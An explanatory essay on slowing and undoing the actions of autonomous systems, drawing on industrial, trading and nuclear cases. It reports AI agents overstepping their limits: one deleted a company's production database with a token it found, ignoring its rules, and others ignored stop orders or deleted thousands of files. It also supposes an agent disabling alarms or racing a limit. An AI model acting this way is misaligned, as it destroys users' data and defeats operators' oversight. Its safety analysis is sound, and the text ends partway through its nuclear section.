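# Reversibility and slow actuation as safety measures for autonomous systems

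## Why fast and permanent actions are hard to correct

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Industrial robots and trading programs have worked this way for decades. AI agents are a more recent example. They are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, send messages and change files. The people responsible for an autonomous system can correct a wrong action by stopping it before it does harm or by reversing the harm afterwards. Slow actuation helps them stop it by limiting how fast the system's decisions take effect in the outside world, so that a person or a monitoring program has time to step in. Reversibility means arranging the system's actions so that someone can restore the earlier state. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 shows why engineers want both.

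### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the company was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in its staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

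The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single deletion command. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The command wiped the live production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

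Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is quick for a person, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds and was already complete. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while drivers were arriving to collect cars.

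The data was later recovered. Crane's post, which drew millions of readers, predates the recovery and describes three months of reservations as gone. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the restoration, and that it took about thirty minutes once Railway's chief executive contacted Crane on the Sunday. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates Crane's confirmation to the Monday.

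Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard 48 hours to change their minds. The programming interface that the agent used had no such delay, because automated deployment scripts had always relied on commands taking effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay there too, and under that rule Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough time to cancel the deletion.

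### Wiener's argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about this kind of accident long before anyone could build such an agent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) opened by entirely rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always interfere with it and change its course. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers from the record of its earlier games and could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

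Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he said they may not do so until after it has finished its task. This can happen if the machine is faster than its operators, even if it is no cleverer, and machines were already faster over a limited range of work. People can still criticize what a machine does, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to seeing it. He argued that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance to prevent disasters.

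A faster switch would not be enough, because control also requires information. Wiener used the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because the brain receives no information about the body's position. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know in time what the machine is doing has much the same problem. Wiener returned to this point in *Cybernetics* when he questioned the common reassurance that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off. To use the switch well, someone has to know when the danger has arrived, and having built the machine does not guarantee that knowledge.

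Wiener illustrated the problem with two stories in which control fails in different ways. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a boy enchants a broom to fetch water for him. He notices the flood but doesn't know the command to stop the broom, and Wiener remarked that a boy who had to look up the spell in his master's library might drown before he found it. An improvised attempt to stop a process can also make the problem worse. In the fuller retelling in *Cybernetics*, the boy snaps the broom in two, and both halves go on fetching water.

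In the other story, a bottle factory runs a program that aims at maximum production. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped, the factory has been making unsalable bottles for six months, and the owner goes bankrupt as a result. Anyone could have turned off the line on any working day of those six months, and each bottle was harmless on its own. The harm grew slowly and nobody saw it, which is a reason not to treat slowness alone as a safeguard.

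Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One response is to specify the purpose more carefully. Another is to make the machine's actions slower or easier to undo. Operators can repair a mistake they were too late to prevent if the action is reversible, and they may still catch a mistake in time if the action is irreversible but slow.

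Arthur Samuel, the American computer scientist who wrote the IBM checkers program, objected in *Science* a few months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer laid down. That is a serious reply to talk of machines with wills of their own, but it largely leaves the argument about timing intact, because the bottle factory does exactly what its program specifies. Samuel also made an exception for malfunctions, which are among the things an operator most needs time to catch. His description fits present-day agents less well than it fitted the programs of 1960, since nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic had written a rule telling the agent to delete a volume when credentials did not match.

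### The steps of correction

To correct a wrong action, someone must notice it, decide to stop it, and send a command. The system must then come to rest before someone repairs the damage. The response time is the total time taken by the steps before the repair, and engineers can estimate it for a particular machine. The intervention window is the time from the start of the wrong action until its harm can no longer be prevented. Prevention works only when the response time is shorter than the intervention window.

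Any one of the steps can fail while the others work. The factory owner failed to notice the problem. In February 2026, an AI assistant called OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Like the apprentice, Yue noticed the problem but had trouble stopping it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the orders she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer on which the assistant was working. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed an instruction to run nothing at all. The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

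At PocketOS, the time to intervene ran out before anyone had begun the first step, and a single command did all the damage, so there was nothing to interrupt. Many other deletions can be interrupted partway. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that an agent running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at an even rate, a person who stopped the agent after thirty seconds would have saved about 70 percent of them. Reacting that quickly is hard for someone who is not already watching the screen. If the agent had worked at a tenth of the speed, stopping it after thirty seconds would have saved about 97 percent.

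Slow actuation leaves more time to notice a problem, decide what to do and send a command. It does not improve any of those steps, so it helps only if some signal reaches a person or a monitor during the extra time. Running the bottle factory at half speed would have given its owner twelve months instead of six before the same pile of bottles built up, but an owner who never looked at the sales figures would still have gone bankrupt a little later.

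Reversibility helps with the repair and makes the earlier steps somewhat less urgent, because a late reaction can still be useful. Timing still matters, though, since most means of undoing an action expire. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour grace period starting then would end on Sunday afternoon, too early for a company that had nobody on duty until Monday morning. Harm can also spread while the repair is pending. The rental firms needed their records on Saturday morning, and restoring them on Sunday or Monday could not undo the disruption that had already happened.

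Railway's delayed deletion combines reversibility with slow actuation. The volume disappears from use at once, but Railway waits two days before erasing it, and anyone with access can cancel the erasure during that time. Abdelwahab summarizes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast." This delays only the irreversible step, which is much less disruptive than slowing down everything an agent does.

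### Halting, aborting and undoing

People often use "stop" to mean different things. Suppose a cook has oil heating on the stove and a bowl of beaten eggs on the counter when someone tells them to leave the house immediately.

To halt is to take no further action. A cook who halts puts down the whisk and walks out, and the oil keeps heating until it catches fire. To abort is to stop the plan and neutralize what it has set in motion, so a cook who aborts turns off the burner before leaving. To undo is to restore the earlier state in every respect that matters. The cook can pour the cooled oil back into its bottle but can't put the eggs back into their shells. To compensate is to make up for an effect later without erasing it, as the cook would by buying more eggs the next day.

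Halting is the easiest of these to build, and in this kitchen it is the most dangerous. It is enough by itself only when the system is already in a safe state, one in which people can leave it without further harm. A halt was the right request for Yue's inbox because it would have prevented further deletions, though it would not have restored any deleted messages. An abort requires more preparation, because someone must know what activity the system has started elsewhere and have a way to shut that activity down. AI safety researchers call plans that include such a way from the start "abortable."

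Undoing an action is the most demanding kind of correction, and whether an action counts as undone depends on which of its effects matter. Theorists have tried to define this formally. Railway reversed the data loss by restoring the data. The rental firms' disrupted Saturday could only be compensated for, which Crane did by spending a day piecing bookings together by hand.

### Goals and willingness to stop

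Slowing a system's actions or making them reversible does not give it good goals. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from his son's employer after factory machinery kills the son. The wish would have been just as badly worded if the payment had taken a year to arrive. Similarly, restoring a database does not change the agent that deleted it, and the agent may well delete the database again if it meets the same credential mismatch and has access to the same token. Delay and reversibility give operators a chance to find out that the goal or the method was wrong, but the operators still have to change it.

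Neither reversibility nor slow actuation makes a system willing to let people stop it. Wiener compared the problem to slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The PocketOS agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it carried out the deletion anyway, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing." When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, though a language model's later account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

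A delay in the provider's software doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it has to cover every route to the same result. The PocketOS agent used the one route that Railway had left without a delay, though nothing suggests that the agent was looking for a way around it. A system that did look for one would be a harder problem, because it could disable the alarm or target the off-site copies during the 48 hours that operators have to cancel a deletion.

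## How slow an action must be to be interrupted

How slow an action must be depends on how quickly the harm arrives and how quickly someone can respond to it. Railway chose a 48-hour delay for deletions. A robot working beside a person may need only a fraction of a second to stop, and an operator in a chemical plant may need half an hour.

### The response-time condition

People can prevent a harm only if their response time, T, is shorter than the intervention window. Both periods start when the wrong action starts, so T includes the time before anyone notices the problem.

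Some harms have a single deadline. A robot arm either stops before it reaches someone's hand or it doesn't. Other harms build up, and a late stop still saves something. For those, the loss L is roughly

L ≈ r × T + A

where r is the rate of harm and A is the aftermath, meaning any harm that stopping causes or fails to prevent. Commands that the system has already sent elsewhere belong in A, because they may run after the system itself has halted.

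If an agent is wrongly deleting 100 customer records a second and its operators need 60 seconds to stop it, they lose 6,000 records. If the agent has also left 500 deletions in a queue that nobody clears, they lose 6,500.

Now suppose the company can tolerate losing at most 300 records. At 100 a second, the agent reaches that number in three seconds, which is the intervention window for keeping the loss within the bound. The company can build an automatic monitor that reacts in under three seconds, or it can slow the agent down. Writing B for the largest acceptable loss and rearranging the formula gives the highest safe rate:

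r ≤ (B − A) / T

With an empty queue, the limit is 300 / 60, or five records a second. If up to 60 deletions could be waiting in the queue, the limit drops to four a second. A legitimate job of 360,000 deletions that takes an hour at the original speed would take 20 hours at five a second.

The calculation depends on an accurate figure for T. If the operators usually respond in 60 seconds but sometimes take ten minutes, an agent deleting five records a second will sometimes delete 3,000 records. An operator who wants a firm bound has to use the longest plausible response time, which can make the safe rate impractically low.

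The formula also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate, which is wrong for anything that spreads. If harm starts at a rate r₀ and grows exponentially at a rate g, the loss before the stop is r₀ × (e^(gT) − 1) / g. A fault that starts by corrupting one record a second and doubles its rate every ten seconds corrupts about 900 records in 60 seconds, compared with 60 at a constant rate, and about 59,000 in 120 seconds. Halving the starting rate would halve these losses, but stretching the doubling time to 20 seconds would cut the 60-second loss to about 200. When harm grows exponentially, it is better to limit the growth rate first, which is also why nuclear engineers limit how fast a reactor's power can rise.

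### Four forms of slow actuation

Designers can slow a system down by capping its rate, delaying each action, dividing the work into steps with a check after each, or capping the total.

A **rate limit** caps the number of actions in a given time. It is useful against harm that comes from many small, similar actions, such as deleting records, sending unwanted emails or making mistaken payments. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command.

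A **delay before an action takes effect** suits single irreversible actions, provided someone can see and cancel them while they are pending. If every action waits for a time D, the loss from a steady stream of them falls to r × (T − D), or to zero if D is longer than T. With a delay of 61 seconds, the agent in the example could keep issuing 100 deletions a second, and operators who always finished responding within 60 seconds could cancel all of them. The delay postpones each result without reducing the number of deletions per hour, but an agent that needs the result of one action before choosing the next must wait every time.

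A **cap on step size with a check between steps** is useful for mistakes that can be seen only in their results, and for mistakes that later work would build on. For example, an agent might delete 300 records, then wait while another program compares the remaining records with those that should remain. A reliable check limits the loss to one batch of 300. If the check misses one bad batch in five, independently each time, the average loss rises to 375 records. Companies use the same method when they install new software on a few machines before the rest.

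A **total budget** suits harm that nobody notices. For example, an agent may delete 300 records in total, then must stop until a person renews the allowance. This limit holds even if nobody ever responds, because the agent stops automatically. But the budget also stops legitimate work, and if people get used to renewing it without checking, it becomes a very slow rate limit.

### Process safety time

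Engineers who design chemical plants and refineries already make this comparison, and they call the intervention window "process safety time". *Configuring the safety program*, part of a Siemens manual for plant control systems, describes it as how long operators can leave a process to itself without creating a dangerous situation. The manual requires a safety function's maximum response time, not just its average, to be shorter than this.

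*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) estimates the time between an alarm and the hazard it warns of. It divides the difference between the value at which the alarm sounds and the value at which the hazard occurs by the rate of change. Engineers seldom know exactly when a vessel will burst, so the paper uses the vessel's design limit as the dangerous value. It then runs the fault through a simulation of the plant, because temperatures and pressures rarely change at a constant rate.

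One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a compressor in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. The gas leaving the compressor is normally at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. They simulated the loss of the refrigerant that keeps the gas cool and tracked its temperature. An operator must detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act while the temperature rises the 40 degrees from the alarm to the limit. An industry guideline recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this. The operator would have 20 minutes only if the temperature rose by an average of no more than two degrees a minute.

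It rose much faster than that. The other two faults that Akintoye and Harrow worked through, rising pressure in a distillation column and falling liquid at its base, also left far less time than the guideline recommends. They concluded that an alarm and an operator could not count as effective protection against any of the three. In such cases, plants use an automatic system, made up of a sensor, a logic unit and usually a valve or switch, that responds without an operator. This removes the slowest part of the response but does not slow the process itself.

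Engineers disagree about when to start timing. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard that Akintoye and Harrow quote, starts at the original failure, while their own equation starts at the alarm. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts when the process reaches the value that triggers the automatic system, because the time of the original fault may be unknown. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) avoids confusion by giving the time before the trigger and the time after it separate names. Any of these starting points works if both the window and the response are measured from it. Measuring the window from the first wrong action but the response from the alarm leaves out the time before anyone knew something was wrong.

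Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from IEC 61508, a general safety standard, in which the window for preventing an accident ends when the preventive action has to be complete. This can be well before the accident. For example, if a tank will overflow in 60 seconds and liquid already in the pipe will keep arriving after the valve closes, the valve has to close in less than 60 seconds.

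A common rule of thumb keeps the response time of an automatic safety system below half the process safety time. Dearden calls this rule somewhat arbitrary and works out how much ageing it allows for. Safety systems slow with age as valves stick and sensors get dirty, and the rule lets the response time double before the system misses its deadline. Doubling over ten years means slowing by 10 percent of the original figure each year, or about 7 percent a year compounded. Dearden considers this far too pessimistic for an electrical switch on a clean process and suggests 0.5 percent a year instead. If the company in the deletion example adopted the half rule, it would plan for a response of 120 seconds and limit its agent to 2.5 records a second. A similar margin seems sensible for human responders, who may be slower to act on an alarm if they have not heard one for a year.

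### Robots that slow down near people

Factories once kept most industrial robots behind fences. A robot that shares its space with people needs another way to avoid hitting them, such as adjusting its speed to the distance of the nearest person. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the rules for this in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard, incorporated the specification's content.

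The robot must be able to stop before it and the person meet, so the distance between them must never fall below a protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula as a sum of six distances:

- how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes;
- how far the robot moves before it starts to brake;
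- how far the robot moves while braking;
- how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it;
- the uncertainty in the person's measured position;
- the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Suppose a robot arm is moving toward a worker at 1.5 meters per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. Braking takes another 0.3 seconds. If the system does not measure the worker's speed, it assumes 1.6 meters per second, so the worker could cover 0.64 meters in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops. The robot travels 0.15 meters before braking and 0.225 meters while braking. Allowing 0.2 meters for the last three items on the list brings the total to about 1.2 meters.

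At half the speed, the same robot needs about 0.73 meters. Even a stationary robot needs 0.36 meters under these assumptions, because the person is still moving and the sensors are imperfect. The person's movement accounts for more than half of the original 1.2 meters, and slowing the robot reduces that part only by shortening its braking time.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves a slightly simplified version of the formula for the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person at a given distance. For the robot above, that speed is about 0.87 meters per second when the worker is 0.8 meters away, 0.31 at 0.5 meters, and zero at 0.36 meters. This is the same step as deriving the limit of five records a second from the acceptable loss, except that the robot recalculates its limit as the person moves, so it loses no speed when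 nobody is near.

Some factories use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning zone and an inner protective zone. The robot runs at full speed when both zones are clear, slows proportionally as someone crosses the warning zone, and stops when they enter the protective zone.

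These precautions slow production, especially because most sensors cannot tell a person from a delivery cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to distinguish them and letting robots come closer to carts than to people, because a collision with a cart costs only money. A designer could similarly let a software agent work quickly on scratch files but much more slowly on live customer data.

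### The Flash Crash

Many automated systems in stock and futures markets act faster than people can follow. On May 6, 2010, American markets fell steeply and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their official findings that September, which are collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' account at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

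At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The selling program had a rate limit of a kind, a target of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. But volume rose as prices fell, so the limit allowed faster selling.

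The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone would have filled those orders in about 23 seconds.

At that point, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. Prices stabilized and soon began to rise. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

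CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders supply the missing orders and so led to the recovery. This is plausible and fits the timing, but the company was describing its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. An advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that committee members warned five seconds could be too short after major news. Trading programs can place new orders in that time, but a person can hardly find out what has happened.

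The pause also covered only one market. Prices of many individual shares and funds, which trade elsewhere, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level.

The harm from selling 75,000 contracts in the crash also depended on the speed of the sale, because buyers need time to arrive. By contrast, an agent that deletes 6,000 records does the same damage whether it takes a minute or a day, if nobody stops it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who usually bridge the gap between sellers and buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them over the four days studied. If the fund had sold at a pace those traders could absorb, it would probably have done much less harm even with nobody watching. Slow actuation can reduce this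 kind of harm directly, as well as giving people time to step in.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of American share trading, sent faulty orders to the market for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

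Over several days, Knight installed new software in stages on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. The stages were a sensible precaution because they limited the size of each step, but without a check between them, they didn't reveal the mistake.

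The eighth server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program originally had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest the program. When the market opened on August 1, new orders activated the program, and it kept buying and selling after the customers' orders had been filled because the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute while the fault lasted.

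Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error to a group of Knight employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If they had, they could have started responding almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade.

Senior staff noticed large holdings building up in one account soon after the opening. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. At that average pace, an automatic $2 million limit would have tripped in under a second. Instead, Knight relied on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

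Even after Knight's engineers noticed the problem, the system stayed connected to the market while they searched for the cause. While trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running the old program too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Even a prompt disconnection would have left the company holding the shares it had already accumulated, which correspond to the aftermath term in the loss formula.

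The SEC's rule for brokers, which was already in force, requires several of the limits that Knight lacked. Brokers must have controls that can reject orders of the wrong size or price, whether assessed individually or over a short period, and that keep the firm's total orders within a capital threshold. The SEC also noted that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

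### What trading halts do to traders

Exchanges now use pauses of many lengths. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists limits at declines of 7, 13 and 20 percent for most of the trading day. In the last hour, trading stops for two minutes if a contract moves more than 3.5 percent within an hour. The evidence that such measures calm a market is less clear than the Flash Crash might suggest.

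The effect of a trading halt is hard to measure, partly because exchanges halt trading on turbulent days, so trading after a halt is likely to be turbulent anyway. In a 1994 study of the New York Stock Exchange, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin tried to allow for this by comparing halts in individual shares with similar price movements that had not led to a halt. On the first full day afterwards, the halted shares had more than three times the trading volume of the comparison group, and their prices were also more volatile.

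Halts can also change what traders do beforehand. If investors expect a halt soon, those who want to sell have a reason to sell at once, and their selling brings the halt nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, analyzes it with a mathematical model of investors who trade to share risk. In the model, a rule that halts trading after a large fall lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so the market is more likely to reach the level that triggers the halt.

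In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a major share index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both levels on the rule's first day and again three days later, when it closed within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities then suspended the rule. Share prices were under pressure for other reasons that week, so it is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused, but the market behaved much as the magnet effect would predict.

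A five-second pause gives traders far less reason to rush than a closure for the day, since they won't be stuck with unwanted shares for long. That may be why the pause in 2010 looks better than the Chinese rule. Any system that can predict a halt and does better by acting before it could rush in the same way. For example, an agent that learned its deletion allowance was about to be frozen might use up the rest first. A limit that always applies to every action gives less opportunity for this than one that takes effect at a known threshold.

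### Hard cases for slow actuation

Some actions, such as operating a valve to prevent an explosion, are useful only if they are fast. Designers can therefore slow only the actions that move a system away from a safe state and leave those that move it toward one as fast as possible. Collaborative robots already work this way, with a limit on how fast they approach a person but not on how quickly they brake.

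That answer works only if the system has a safe state to move toward, and not every system does. Analog Devices describes stopping a motor as the typical safe response, "unless it's a flying airplane." The answer also doesn't settle who decides that an emergency exists. If the system can declare one itself and then take any action at full speed, the speed limit offers little protection. A short list of fast actions that engineers have prepared and tested in advance is safer than a general exemption. At Knight, disconnecting from the market could have been on such a list, whereas staff were improvising under pressure when they removed software from working servers.

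Harm can also be too gradual to notice, as it was for Wiener's bottle factory, and slowing a system down can make its harm even harder to detect. Suppose a monitor warns the operators of the record-deleting agent once 500 records are missing, and they then need 60 seconds to stop it. At 100 records a second they lose 6,500, and at five a second they lose 800. At one record a minute they lose only 501, but the warning takes more than eight hours to come. No speed limit can bring the loss below 500. If the monitor looks for unusually fast deletion instead of counting the total, a slow enough agent will never set it off.

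A cumulative budget deals with this better than a rate limit, provided it counts the right thing. A cap on unsold stock would have stopped the bottle factory, while a cap on bottles per day would have let it continue indefinitely. The count also has to be correct. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a tank filled gradually while its level sensor was not working, so the operator never received the high-level alarm. A separate safety switch also failed to shut off the flow, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion.

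Many slow systems can add up to a fast one. Twenty copies of an agent, each limited to five deletions a second, can together delete 100 a second. The remedy is a shared limit at the database or bank account that counts every action, whichever copy sent it. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the firm as a whole. A shared limit works less well when the copies belong to different owners or act in different places. In 2010, the futures exchange could pause every E-mini trader at once, but it had no control over the shares that were falling elsewhere.

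The most difficult case is a system that acts slowly but plans quickly. While a person spends an hour reviewing one proposed action, a program may compare thousands of alternatives. Its plans can then become harder to understand, so reviewers take longer to respond. If a reviewer can properly check 400 lines of code in an hour, a program that submits 10,000 lines creates 25 hours of work, however slowly it submits them. A planner can also achieve more with each action, which makes a limit on the number of actions less effective at limiting the harm they might do.

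Designers can address part of this problem by limiting effects instead of actions. A cap of five records a second limits the loss to 300 records in 60 seconds, however capable the planner is, provided the cap covers every route to the records. Designers can cap payments and physical movement in similar ways. They can also make each step small enough for a reviewer to check before the next begins. But some harms do not come in countable units. A single message can reveal a secret or persuade someone to do something disastrous, so a cap on messages per hour does not usefully limit the harm. Delaying a message helps only if a reviewer can recognize what is wrong with it.

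## How nuclear reactors are made slow to speed up and quick to stop

In the wrong conditions, a nuclear reactor's power can double many times in a second. Yet operators have controlled reactors since 1942 with rods that take seconds or minutes to move. This is possible partly because a small share of the neutrons in a reactor are released late. Engineers have also limited how fast anyone can raise a reactor's power, and they have made the emergency shutdown, or scram, as fast as they can.

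### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Most reactors run on uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split (fission), releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape and other materials absorb some, but the rest may split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in a chain reaction.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, 100 fissions lead to 90, those lead to 81, and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the power is steady and the reactor is "critical." If k is above 1, the power grows exponentially. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as boron or cadmium, so pushing them in lowers k and pulling them out raises it.

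The speed of growth also depends on ℓ, the average time from one fission to the next. When k is only slightly above 1, the power doubles in roughly this time:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × ℓ / (k − 1)

More than 99 percent of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge almost at the instant of fission. In a graphite reactor, a prompt neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second before it escapes or something absorbs it. Its lifetime is usually much shorter in water-cooled reactors. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) gives 0.000061 seconds for SL-1, a small American army reactor.

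The other neutrons, about 0.65 percent for uranium-235, are delayed. They come from fragments of the split nuclei, some of which release a neutron later as they decay. The delay ranges from a fraction of a second to more than a minute and averages about 13 seconds. Assuming a prompt lifetime of 0.001 seconds, the average over all neutrons is

ℓ ≈ 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.0855 seconds

The delayed neutrons therefore make the average more than 80 times as long, although there is only about one of them in every 150.

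This average is useful only while the chain reaction needs delayed neutrons to sustain it. If k is 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 0.9935 × 1.0006, or about 0.994. Each generation of prompt neutrons is slightly smaller than the last, so the power can grow only as fast as delayed neutrons arrive to make up the difference. A training course from PDHengineer explains that this gives ordinary machinery and human operators time to keep up.

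Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth. The reactor is then "prompt critical," and the delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power. According to General Electric's figures for SL-1, the power would have grown by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every 6 milliseconds with k about 1.7 percent above 1, every 3.5 milliseconds at 2.4 percent, and every 2 milliseconds at 3.6 percent.

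### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, from graphite blocks and uranium under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. On December 2, 1942, Fermi told a colleague to pull the last control rod out another 12 inches, and predicted that this time the reaction would sustain itself. According to the Nuclear Museum, k reached 1.0006 and Fermi let the power rise to half a watt. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings amount to an increase of about 16,000 times.

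The formula above gives a doubling time of about 98 seconds for this value of k. That is reasonably close to two minutes, since the calculation treats all the delayed neutrons as if they had the same delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the same k would have produced much faster growth:

| Neutrons counted at k = 1.0006 | Average time between fissions | Doubling time | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
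| Prompt and delayed | 0.0855 s | 98 s | 23 minutes |
| Prompt only, graphite pile | 0.001 s | 1.2 s | 16 seconds |
| Prompt only, SL-1's neutron lifetime | 0.000061 s | 0.07 s | 1 second |

Fermi's emergency measures depended on people. According to the encyclopedia article *Chicago Pile 1*, Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod into the pile. Three graduate students waited on top of the pile with buckets of cadmium solution in case the rods failed, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chicago Pile-1*. If one of these people had needed ten seconds to act, the power would have risen by about 6 percent, compared with about 400-fold with prompt neutrons alone.

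The team had this much time only because Fermi, who knew about delayed neutrons, kept k less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* points out that some unknown effect could have raised k to 1.02 as the reaction grew, faster than anyone could pour in the cadmium. Assuming a neutron lifetime of 0.001 seconds, the power would then have doubled about 20 times a second. The axe and the buckets would have given little protection if Fermi had been wrong about the physics.

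### Limits on raising the power

Once a reactor passes prompt critical, its power can grow enormously before any mechanical rod has moved far enough to have an effect, so designers have to keep it from reaching that point.

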